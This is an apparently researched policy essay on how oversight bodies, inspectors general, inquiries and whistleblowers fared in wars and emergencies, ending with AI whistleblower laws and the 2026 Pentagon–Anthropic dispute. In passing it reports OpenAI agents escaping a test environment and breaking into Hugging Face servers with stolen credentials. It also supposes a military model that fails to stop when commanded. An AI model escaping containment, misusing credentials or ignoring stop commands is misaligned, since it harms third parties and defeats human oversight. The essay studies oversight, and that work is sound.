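The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) lost access as the war went badly. Travel restrictions tightened from 2013, trips inside the country stopped with the pandemic in March 2020, and the last staff left when the Afghan government fell in August 2021. Some potential witnesses were afraid to come to the American embassy, where guards asked for their names and the purpose of their visit. Investigators had a legal right to inspect projects, but that did not make it safe to travel to a building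 site in Helmand. In 2017 the American military also classified figures on the size and losses of the Afghan forces that SIGAR had been publishing for years.

Its reports remained public to the end, and by September 2025 agencies had carried out 1,085 of its nearly 1,500 recommendations, or 73%. The share was 86% at the American aid agency and 59% at the Pentagon. Its investigators helped to convict 171 people. In one case, defective grates on road culverts had already led to the deaths of two soldiers, and investigators found the fault in time to prevent a repeat.

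Yet Defense One's *The $148 billion failure* (2025) says the office's warnings were largely ignored. Both accounts can be right. An agency can fix a contract fairly easily, but admitting that the Afghan army would not survive without American troops would have meant changing the policy. SIGAR identified at least $26 billion in waste, fraud and abuse, more than five times its estimate of $4.6 billion in actual and possible savings. Auditors mostly arrive after the money has been spent, and a similar delay would be a serious weakness in anyone checking an AI system that acts within seconds.

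The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) closed on 31 January 2026. Congress had set the date more than a year earlier, long after the war had ended, and required a final audit before the office closed. SIGAR kept working until then, with less access each year.

### The pandemic committee and the inspectors general

President Trump declared a national emergency over Covid-19 on 13 March 2020. Two weeks later Congress passed a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion and created the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee to oversee the spending. The committee was made up of inspectors general from across the government, had its own $80 million in funding and the power to demand documents, and was due to end in 2025.

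On 30 March the inspectors general chose Glenn Fine, the Pentagon's acting inspector general, as chair of the committee. Fine had led the Justice Department's part of the surveillance investigation a decade earlier. About a week later Trump gave the Pentagon post to someone else. The law gave the president no direct power to dismiss the committee's chair, but the chair had to be an inspector general, so Fine lost that job as well.

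The committee continued under Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general. In June 2020 he and the committee's director warned Congress that, under the Treasury lawyers' reading of the law, agencies would not have to report to the committee on programmes worth more than $1 trillion in total. The committee later compared loan applications with official records and found that $5.4 billion in loans had gone to people using questionable Social Security numbers. In July 2025 Trump signed a bill that extended the committee to 2034. The committee's independence was weakened in its first fortnight, but it kept its access and continued to publish reports, and investigators used its findings.

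After Trump removed several inspectors general in 2020, Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring a president to give it 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal. On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email without the required notice, citing only "changing priorities".

A president may reasonably want to choose inspectors general, and Ronald Reagan also dismissed them when he took office in 1981, though he later rehired some. Congress has since required presidents to give notice and explain such dismissals first. Eight of the inspectors general Trump dismissed sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law. She refused to reinstate them because he could give proper notice and remove them again a month later. The notice requirement does not prevent a president from dismissing inspectors general,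 and in this case the court did not enforce even the explanation.

The offices stayed open under acting heads and kept their legal right to see documents. Because of the dismissals, they failed the test of independence. The effect on the other tests is harder to see, because an acting inspector who hopes to keep the job may start fewer awkward investigations. The council that coordinates inspectors general is established by statute, but in October 2025 the White House budget office withheld money from it, and the council took its shared website offline.

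Trump used no emergency power in any of this, although he had declared emergencies over energy and the Mexican border days earlier. The episode shows how much a president can do to inspectors without emergency powers.

### Ukraine, July 2025

More than three years into martial law, Ukraine's parliament acted against the country's two anti-corruption bodies. The National Anti-Corruption Bureau investigates senior officials, and a specialised prosecutor's office takes the cases to court. Ukraine set up both after the 2014 revolution, under pressure from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund, and foreign experts help choose their leaders.

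On 21 July 2025 the security service and other agencies searched the homes of dozens of staff at Ukraine's National Anti-Corruption Bureau and accused some of working for Russia. The next day members of parliament added clauses to a bill about people missing in the war. The clauses let the prosecutor general, whom the president nominates, read the bureau's files, give its detectives binding instructions, move its cases to other agencies and close cases against top officials. The bill passed with 263 votes, and President Zelensky signed it that night.

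Zelensky argued that the bodies needed clearing of Russian influence and that important cases had dragged on for years. A country at war has good reason to look for enemy agents among investigators with access to secrets, and that would justify vetting or prosecuting the suspects. The law instead gave one political appointee control of every case.

Thousands of people protested in Kyiv and other cities that evening and over the following days, although martial law restricts public gatherings. They were the first large protests against the government since the full-scale invasion. European leaders warned that the law endangered Ukraine's path to EU membership. On 24 July Zelensky sent parliament a bill to restore the bodies' independence. Parliament passed it on 31 July by 331 votes to none, nine days after passing the law it reversed.

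Protesters and funders pushed in the same direction, so their effects are hard to separate. News that the European Commission would hold back about €1.5 billion of aid came on 25 July, after Zelensky had already given way, and the official grounds were other unfinished reforms. That news therefore can't have forced the reversal, although fear of losing such aid may have, since Ukraine's army and pensions both depended on foreign support. The protests made it harder for members of parliament to claim that only foreigners cared.

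On 2 August, two days after the new law, the bureau announced arrests over inflated drone contracts, and the suspects included a member of parliament. In November it exposed kickbacks of about $100 million at the state nuclear power company. One suspect was a former business partner of Zelensky's. Two ministers lost their posts, and the president's chief of staff resigned the day detectives searched his home. The bureau had clearly passed the test of effect. The recovery was incomplete for the people involved, because one of the detectives arrested in July stayed in custody until December.

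### Canada, 2022

In early 2022 truck drivers and others protesting against Covid-19 rules blocked the centre of Ottawa for three weeks and closed several border crossings. On 14 February the government declared a public order emergency under the Emergencies Act of 1988, which nobody had used before. It banned certain gatherings and let banks freeze protesters' accounts without a court order, and the banks froze about 280. The government ended the emergency on 23 February.

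Parliament had written the act to replace a law that governments had used to intern people in both world wars. The act allows courts to review the use of the powers, and it requires the government to open an inquiry within 60 days of the end of an emergency. Parliament must have the report within 360 days. Ministers therefore can't avoid an embarrassing inquiry, as they could in India until they lost an election.

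The Canadian government chose Justice Paul Rouleau to lead the inquiry into its use of the Emergencies Act and wrote the inquiry's terms, which critics said focused too much on the protesters. But Rouleau held public hearings with more than 70 witnesses, including Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, and obtained cabinet papers that governments normally keep secret. Ministers refused to hand over the legal advice they had relied on. That advice mattered because the head of the intelligence service testified that the protests did not meet the definition of a security threat in his own agency's statute, and the government had apparently read the same words more broadly in the Emergencies Act.

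In February 2023 Rouleau concluded, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal standard. He thought reasonable people could disagree, blamed police failures for letting the protest grow, and made 56 recommendations.

The Federal Court disagreed in January 2024. Judge Richard Mosley held that the declaration was unreasonable, that existing laws could have dealt with most of the trouble, and that freezing the accounts violated the right against unreasonable searches. He also admitted that he might have made the same decision had he been in the ministers' place at the time. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in January 2026.

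It is probably a strength that two careful reviews reached opposite answers. An inquiry chosen by ministers leaned towards them on a close question, and the courts gave people whose accounts had been frozen a second hearing. Neither could affect the emergency itself, which had ended after nine days. Their effect is on the next government, which will know that ministers must testify within a year and that a judge may later find against them. This is little help if an emergency lasts six years, because the inquiry's deadline is counted from the end of the emergency.

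### Which features went with survival

The mass dismissal of 2025 differs so much from the story of the pandemic committee that it needs a row of its own.

| Body | Legal footing | Protected money | Outside backers | Review required by law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's Supreme Court | Constitution | Yes | Silenced or in prison | No | Survived in form only |
| US surveillance court | Statute; judges with life tenure | Yes | None who knew | No | Survived in form only until 2007 |
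| Iraq and Afghanistan auditors | Statute | Yes | Members of Congress from both parties | Final audit | Kept working until a planned end |
| Pandemic committee | Statute | Yes | Congress | No | Kept working |
| Inspectors general, 2025 | Statute | Partly | Some senators, without success | No | Offices survived, independence failed |
| Ukraine's anti-corruption bodies | Statute | No | Protesters, the EU and other funders | No | Kept working after nine days' loss |
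| Canada's inquiry | Statute | No | Opposition parties and civil liberties groups | Yes | Did its job |

All of these bodies, including those that failed, had a basis in a statute or constitution, so legal footing can't explain why some failed and others didn't. But it does change what a government has to do to control them. Ukraine's parliament had to vote in public to take over the anti-corruption bureau, and the vote led to street protests. Directors of the American AI testing centre were appointed and left in 2026 without any vote.

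Protected funding does not explain why some institutions withstood pressure and others did not, either. India's judges had it, and the Ukrainian bureau depended on the state budget. Funding probably matters more when a government weakens an institution gradually than when it attacks suddenly.

Outside support is the explanation that best fits these outcomes. Congress rescued Bowen's office, and protesters and foreign governments rescued the Ukrainian bureau. Nobody could do the same for the surveillance court, because almost nobody knew that the president had bypassed it. Secrecy weakens an overseer partly by depriving it of allies. The surveillance programme changed when more people learned of it, first inside the Justice Department and then through newspaper reports.

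But powerful backers are easy to recognise afterwards. Senators from both parties also complained about the dismissals in January 2025, and if Trump had changed his mind, they would now look like the reason. Backing that works in one country is also hard to reproduce in another. Ukraine needed European money to survive, and no foreign funder has that kind of leverage over the US government.

Comparisons within one case are more persuasive because less changes at once. Ukraine's bureau had the same staff and budget throughout July 2025, but it lost and regained its independence that month as the politics changed. The inspectors general had more legal protection in 2025 than in 2020 and still lost more of their leaders. Both comparisons favour Posner and Vermeule's view that politics restrains a government more than law does. Canada is evidence for the view that well-designed law can restrain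 a government, since ministers held the inquiry that the statute required when they would surely have preferred to move on. But the requirement was easy to obey, because the emergency was over and the inquiry delayed nothing that soldiers needed.

Seven bodies, four of which kept working, are too few to settle which feature matters. If four of the seven had an irrelevant feature at random, the chance that they would be the same four that kept working is 1 in 35, because there are 35 ways to choose four from seven. With four such features, the chance that at least one would match by luck is about 11%. The real chance is higher, because whoever decides what counts as a backer already knows which bodies kept working.

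The choice of cases adds another bias. All six became famous, so people outside must have found out and objected, and that outside attention seems to have helped. An inspector whom a ministry quietly stopped inviting to meetings during a war would not be on the list. The cases also don't include any body that had to judge a fast-changing technology that only the people it was checking fully understood.

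## Whistleblowers in wars, emergencies and AI companies

Secrecy can keep auditors out of a programme, so in a war or an emergency its employees may be the only people able to warn anyone outside. Army inspectors did this when they told the Truman Committee about faulty aircraft engines. The cases of three American officials who tried it after 2001 are unusually well documented, because each ended in court or in a legal settlement.

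### Bunnatine Greenhouse and the Iraqi oil contract

Bunnatine Greenhouse was the top civilian contracting official at the US Army Corps of Engineers, so questioning contracts was her job. In early 2003 the Corps was preparing to hire Kellogg Brown & Root (KBR), a subsidiary of Halliburton, to repair Iraq's oil fields after the coming invasion. The contract could be worth up to $7 billion, and the Corps had asked nobody else to bid. According to the timeline in ICIJ's *Documents reveal concern regarding Halliburton contracts*, Greenhouse raised concerns at a Pentagon meeting on 26 February, and the Corps awarded the contract ten days later.

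The Corps had a reasonable case for hurrying. Iraqi troops had set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991, and KBR had already drawn up a plan for fighting such fires. Greenhouse objected mainly to the contract's length, since an emergency might justify skipping competition for a year but this contract could run for five. She had to sign the papers, so she wrote her reservation next to her signature.

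She went on objecting to KBR's contracts. The Center for Public Integrity (2004) found from documents that the Corps had also ignored her objections when it extended the company's work for troops in the Balkans by 11 months, an extension worth about $165 million. She asked for an independent investigation, and in June 2005 she testified to a panel of Senate Democrats. The Corps demoted her two months later, citing her performance, according to Democracy Now!'s *Fired Army Whistleblower Receives $970K for Exposing Halliburton No-Bid Contract in Iraq*. In July 2011 the Corps agreed to pay her $970,000 for lost wages, damages and legal fees.

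The National Whistleblower Center's *Bunnatine Greenhouse* credits Greenhouse with major reforms, but the centre's president was one of her lawyers. The Corps replaced the oil contract with competitively awarded ones in January 2004. Members of Congress had been demanding that for months, so her objection inside the Pentagon may have had little influence on the decision.

### Thomas Drake and the National Security Agency

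Thomas Drake was a senior executive at the NSA. He believed that the agency was wasting money on Trailblazer, a system that outside contractors were building to sift digital communications, and that it had dropped a better in-house system called ThinThread. He complained to his superiors and to congressional staff, and he helped the Pentagon's inspector general with an audit that several of his former colleagues had requested in 2002.

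The audit supported the complaint. Project On Government Oversight's *Inspector General's Report Backs NSA Whistleblower's Allegations of Waste* dates it to December 2004, but the public saw no version until 2011. Drake had argued that the NSA spent $1 billion on something it could have done itself for $3 million, according to The Nation's *Government Case Against Whistleblower Thomas Drake Collapses*. ThinThread never ran at full scale, so that comparison overstates its advantage. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006, when its cost overruns were already well known in Congress. Drake told The Washington Times (2011) that the agency had never accepted the basis for the audit.

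Drake then gave a Baltimore Sun reporter information that he says was unclassified. The FBI searched his home in 2007, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies that carried up to 35 years in prison. An agency that handles secrets has to investigate leaks, and Drake had gone to a reporter without permission. But most of the Espionage Act charges concerned documents connected with his help for the inspector general. The case gave any colleague who followed it a reason not to keep evidence, the thing an inspector general most needs from a witness.

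The prosecution collapsed in June 2011, when Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a government computer. The judge gave him a year's probation and 240 hours of community service. The judge compared Drake's treatment to British tyranny before the American Revolution, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Handling of Drake Leak Case was “Unconscionable,” Court Said* (2011). Ifrah Law's *Judge Delivers Rebuke to Prosecutors in Sentencing NSA Official* reports that the judge also refused to impose a $50,000 fine because of the "financial devastation" Drake had already suffered.

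He never got a remedy. The Pentagon's inspector general rejected his retaliation claim after reviewing only five months of the ten years it covered, according to a press release from his supporters, *Sharp Criticism Follows Rejection of NSA Whistleblower's Retaliation Claim* (Common Dreams, 2015).

### Rick Bright and the pandemic response

Rick Bright directed the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which pays for vaccines and drugs against pandemics and other emergencies. In early 2020 he warned that the government was responding too weakly to Covid-19. He also warned that two malaria drugs, chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, carried safety risks and had not proved effective against the disease. In April the Department of Health and Human Services moved him to a post without staff at the National Institutes of Health. The department said it needed him to work on testing,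 which was also urgent.

On 5 May Bright complained to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates retaliation against federal employees. The office soon found "reasonable grounds" to suspect retaliation, according to The Hill's *Whistleblower scientist settles complaint over Trump COVID-19 response*. But it cannot make a department reinstate anyone without an order from the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. The board had had no members since March 2019, so the office could only ask the department to take Bright back, and the department did not.

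HHS and Bright, the former BARDA director, settled in August 2021 (U.S. Office of Special Counsel, *OSC Announces Settlement Agreement Between HHS and Former BARDA Director*, 2021). Wolfe of Reuters quotes Bright's lawyer as saying that Bright would receive back pay and damages. The investigation of his original warnings was still open. Regulators had withdrawn their emergency authorisation of the malaria drugs in June 2020, probably more because of trial results than because of Bright's complaint.

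| | Greenhouse | Drake | Bright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Superiors, then members of Congress | Superiors, inspectors general and Congress, then a reporter | Superiors, then the Office of Special Counsel |
| Official response | Demotion | Prosecution | Reassignment |
| Time from punishment to remedy | About six years | No remedy | About 16 months |
| Effect of the warning | Contract went ahead; later reforms hard to trace to her | Audit agreed, but stayed secret | Hard to separate from trial results |

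None of the three stopped the decision they objected to in time. Drake, whose work was the most secret, fared worst, though he was also the only one prosecutors suspected of leaking classified information. Greenhouse and Bright both settled after the presidency had changed parties, so they were negotiating with officials who had less reason to defend the original decisions.

Fame skews this sample too, because a warning that a manager heeds seldom ends in court.

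### What surveys of federal employees found

The MSPB has surveyed federal employees about whistleblowing several times since 1980. The share who had seen waste or lawbreaking in the past year fell from about 45% in 1980 to 18% in 1992 and 11% in 2010. About 30% of the people who saw something reported it in the early 1980s, and about half did by 1992. In both 1992 and 2010, roughly a third of those whose bosses or colleagues knew they had made a report said they had suffered reprisals or threats.

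The 2010 survey also asked what would make people speak up. Danger to human life mattered most, and whether the agency would act on the report mattered more than fear of punishment. A law against retaliation may therefore do little good if employees think nobody will act on their reports.

More recent figures are hard to compare with these. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's surveys of American workers in general, the share of those reporting misconduct who said they had suffered retaliation rose from 44% in 2017 to 79% in 2020. Managers probably did not become that much more vindictive in three years, so the result must depend a good deal on who is surveyed and what counts as retaliation.

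A survey of current staff also misses people who have left. Suppose 100 employees report wrongdoing, 50 suffer reprisals, and half of those 50 resign or lose their jobs. The next survey reaches the remaining 75, of whom 25 describe reprisals. It finds a rate of one in three, although the true rate was one in two. Surveys can also overstate the rate, because some people who blame a bad appraisal on their reporting may have deserved the appraisal.

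The reprisal rate in the MSPB's surveys was about the same in 2010, when the United States was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, as in 1992, when it was at peace. This is weak evidence about emergencies because most of the respondents had nothing to do with either war. The samples also left out employees of the NSA, other intelligence agencies and private contractors, who are the people most likely to work on a secret military AI model.

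### Who may hear a classified warning

An employee who gives secrets to a journalist may be committing a crime, even if the secrets reveal one. The lawful recipients are people with both the clearance and the authority to hear the complaint. In an intelligence agency, the usual route to Congress for an urgent matter has these steps:

1. The employee takes the complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible.
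2. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees of Congress.
3. If it does not, the employee may still go to the committees, but must first get instructions from the head of the agency on how to do so securely.

The head of the agency has a role in every version of this complaint process, even when the complaint is about that person. A classified complaint filed in May 2025 alleged that Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had withheld access to intelligence for political reasons. The acting inspector general found that this allegation did not appear credible, according to Newsday. Congressional leaders did not receive the complaint until 2 February 2026.

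According to a letter to Gabbard from two senior Democrats, the inspector general said that an acting general counsel had never informed her that she owed the complainant security instructions (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). The two Democrats wrote that three weeks later the complainant still had no instructions, and Gabbard's office had refused to show congressional leaders the underlying intelligence report. Gabbard's press secretary denied any delay and called the complaint baseless (Klepper, 2026). It may well have been baseless, but the law gives the complainant a route to Congress either way, because an inspector general can be wrong.

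A temporary official in a single post may therefore be enough to stall a complaint. When an inspector general is absent, the office can usually still accept complaints because a deputy takes over. Steps that need a decision from a particular person or board are more easily disrupted. From January 2017 to March 2022, the MSPB lacked the two members it needed to rule on appeals, and about 3,800 cases piled up.

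People who receive complaints can also suffer for it. In 2019 Michael Atkinson, then inspector general for the intelligence agencies, judged credible a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The complaint reached Congress in about six weeks and led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April. Six years later, ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026) accused him of helping to manufacture a conspiracy. His experience may make a successor more hesitant to back a similar complaint.

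The general whistleblower law for federal employees excludes the NSA. Separate rules forbid reprisals against intelligence staff but give victims no right to sue. These rules also cover security clearances, which matters because clearance hearings have sometimes given the accused little chance to respond. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (2024) found that a Navy official had retaliated against a complainant by recommending that their access to classified information be revoked.

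Employees also need to know that they may report. Congress bars agencies from enforcing a secrecy agreement with their staff unless it says that the right to report wrongdoing still applies. In August 2026, the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026) found that the agency could not list all the agreements it had written. The inspectors found five by searching its files. Four did not mention whistleblowing, including one for people who test systems, and the fifth had outdated wording. The template for access to compartmented programmes also lacked the required text. Staff get yearly training on their rights, and managers agreed to correct the forms. The gap still matters for AI oversight because the NSA's director decides which AI models fall under the government's classified testing.

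In May 2026 the Office of Personnel Management proposed a wider secrecy agreement for the rest of the government, covering unpublished information on agency operations, personnel matters, procurement and internal deliberations (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). It was meant to apply only to information that the law already protects. The advocacy group Protect Democracy (2026) replied that employees would censor themselves and that inspectors general and Congress would learn less. On 8 December the office issued a final version that asks for a certification instead of a contract. *OPM finalizes NDA, albeit with concessions* (Wagner, 2026) reports lawyers' warnings that the final version will still discourage whistleblowers. Greenhouse's objections were about procurement, one of the subjects the draft listed.

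### Whistleblower clauses in AI laws

AI company employees have a different problem, because the danger they want to report may not be illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that most American whistleblower protections for private-sector employees cover only particular kinds of lawbreaking. It describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

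California's SB 53 bars frontier model developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and may report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

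These clauses are narrow in two ways. They count a risk as catastrophic only if it threatens more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and they protect only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who discovers a danger may have no claim under the act. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the restriction on who qualifies to late amendments.

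The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more. It would protect an employee who reasonably believes there is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Federal employees have worked under a similar standard for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues say courts applying it have not required a catastrophe to be imminent. The bill would also stop companies from forcing whistleblower disputes into private arbitration.

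It was still not law in early December 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text, expanded to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress often drops amendments in the final negotiations over that bill, and the House was still working on it on 8 December, the date on the text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, so California's protections could also disappear before federal ones are in place.

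A warning can still have an effect when the person giving it has no legal protection. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a major reason three senators negotiated an AI safety bill in September 2026. But a resignation works mainly through publicity, which a person holding military secrets can't safely seek.

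### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dismissals followed an incident in July, when OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

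OpenAI said it dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information they had shared.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) describes the researchers' side, which they gave in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The researchers feared other staff would now be less willing to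 disagree openly.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company that gives outside evaluators access still needs rules about what its staff may send them, and an employee can break such a rule while trying to make an evaluation work. An outsider can't judge how far each account is true without seeing the messages and knowing whether OpenAI had punished similar breaches unrelated to safety, and neither is public.

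SB 53 might not have protected the researchers even if their account is entirely accurate. It covers reports to public authorities and to people inside the company, and METR is neither. An evaluator's access agreement could name the employees who may speak to the evaluator and protect what they say, but that protection would come from the contract rather than from SB 53.

### An employee working on a classified military model

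Suppose an engineer at a Californian AI company finds that a model on a classified Pentagon network sometimes fails to stop when commanded, and the managers will not delay its use. The engineer's best legal protection probably comes from an older law on defence contractors rather than any law written for AI.

| Law | Would it protect the engineer? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Possibly, if safety risks are part of the job | Excludes risks from lawful federal activity |
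| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Probably | Not yet law |
| Defence contractor whistleblower law | Yes, for most Pentagon contracts | Excludes work for intelligence agencies |
| Intelligence whistleblower rules | Yes, if the customer is an agency such as the NSA | No right to sue |

SB 53 fails mostly because it excludes lawful federal activity, which would probably cover a military operation. California's attorney general also has no general right to receive classified information, so the engineer would have to go to a federal authority or a cleared manager.

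The defence contractor law protects employees who report gross mismanagement of a contract, a breach of law related to it, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, a Pentagon official who oversees the contract or certain managers in their company. The secrecy rules still apply, so the person who hears the details must have the right clearance. The engineer might also struggle to show that a danger to soldiers or foreign civilians is a danger to "public" safety. If the contract required the company to test the stop command, reporting a breach of that requirement would be safer.

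A Senate bill would make the Pentagon set new reporting requirements for its large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Such requirements could help employees by giving them a specific duty to point to when their company leaves something out of a report.

The engineer would probably do best to take the complaint to the Pentagon's inspector general, whose office has staff with security clearances. If the company retaliated, the inspector general would have 180 days to investigate, with a possible extension, before the engineer could expect a decision or go to court. The Pentagon could keep using the model in the meantime.

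## The Pentagon, Anthropic and outside evaluators in 2026

In early 2026 Anthropic warned the Pentagon that its model Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system chooses a target and fires without a human decision. The company also refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, excluded Anthropic from its supply chain, and Anthropic sued while the United States was at war with Iran.

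### From the January memorandum to the blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always ruled out the two disputed uses. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts.

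In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its limits if it wanted Claude on a new military AI platform. The company agreed to remove most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI services contract. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails that the lawmakers who wrote surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do, and that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

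Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable and said other suppliers had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make it supply Claude without the limits.

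A government would normally use the DPA on a company it considers essential and a supply chain designation on one it considers unsafe to use. A company can be both, but making the two threats together suggests that Hegseth mainly wanted Anthropic to sign. He never issued the DPA order. Officials turned to the act in June 2026 for munitions, the kind of production Congress had in mind in 1950, and a November press report mentioned it in connection with Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. An AI company therefore has reason to take a DPA threat seriously.

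Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to stop. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The government's personnel office blocked Claude that day, and the next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it.

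Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memorandum about the risk afterwards, on 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received it on 4 March, and the same day Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing that "we are very close here". The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude.

During the war, the military confirmed that it was using "advanced AI tools" against Iran and that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News. The Pentagon also said that it did not want either of the disputed uses. If that is true, the two sides disagreed about who should decide on such uses, not about a planned operation.

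### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth cited two laws against Anthropic that let officials exclude a technology supplier without a declared emergency. Both require officials to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The table draws on the California judgment and on *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an opinion of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

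| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Annual defence act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies use |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none beforehand | Before the decision, unless the need is urgent |
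| Where a supplier can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Both laws define the risk as sabotage, the malicious addition of unwanted functions, or similar interference that could spy on or disrupt a system. Of the powers Hegseth used, the urgency clause in section 4713 is the closest to an emergency power. It lets an agency head act immediately and hear the supplier's objections afterwards. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, calls the statute rarely used and notes that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

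Congress allowed challenges under section 4713 only in the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to bring two cases, both of which it filed on 9 March. The two courts were judging the same events under different statutes, and neither had to follow the other's rulings.

### How the war affected the courts

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, who was assigned the California case, temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the section 3252 designation. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and buy from another supplier, as long as it did so lawfully. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

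On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. The three judges compared the harm each side would suffer in the meantime and did not decide the legal questions, which they called "novel and difficult".

The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover. But they considered its losses mostly financial and fairly contained, and found no sign that the exclusion had silenced the company. Amodei had told staff that the public saw Anthropic as the heroes and that its app had reached second place in the app store. The judges also thought that a stay would force the military to keep dealing with a supplier it did not want, and they were unwilling to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

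This is an unusually clear example of judicial deference in wartime, because the judges cited the war as a reason. They still let the case proceed and heard arguments less than six weeks later. Judge Lin had ruled against the government during the same war. The rulings likely differed partly because her order let the Pentagon choose its own software, while the D.C. Circuit believed that a stay would interfere with that choice. Judges may find it easier to protect a company in wartime when doing so doesn't affect the military's equipment.

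Even on this accelerated timetable, the D.C. Circuit did not rule until 206 days after Hegseth signed the determination, when the 180-day period for removing Claude had already ended.

### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

On 27 August Judge Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She agreed that courts owe the government deference on national security, but found almost no evidence to defer to.

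Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it could do neither, because a delivered model does not change, Anthropic cannot access it, and a new version goes into use only after the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers have tested and approved it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, so its only remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

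Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert attacks by hostile parties. Arguing openly and stubbornly about a contract does not make a supplier an adversary, even if officials come to distrust it.

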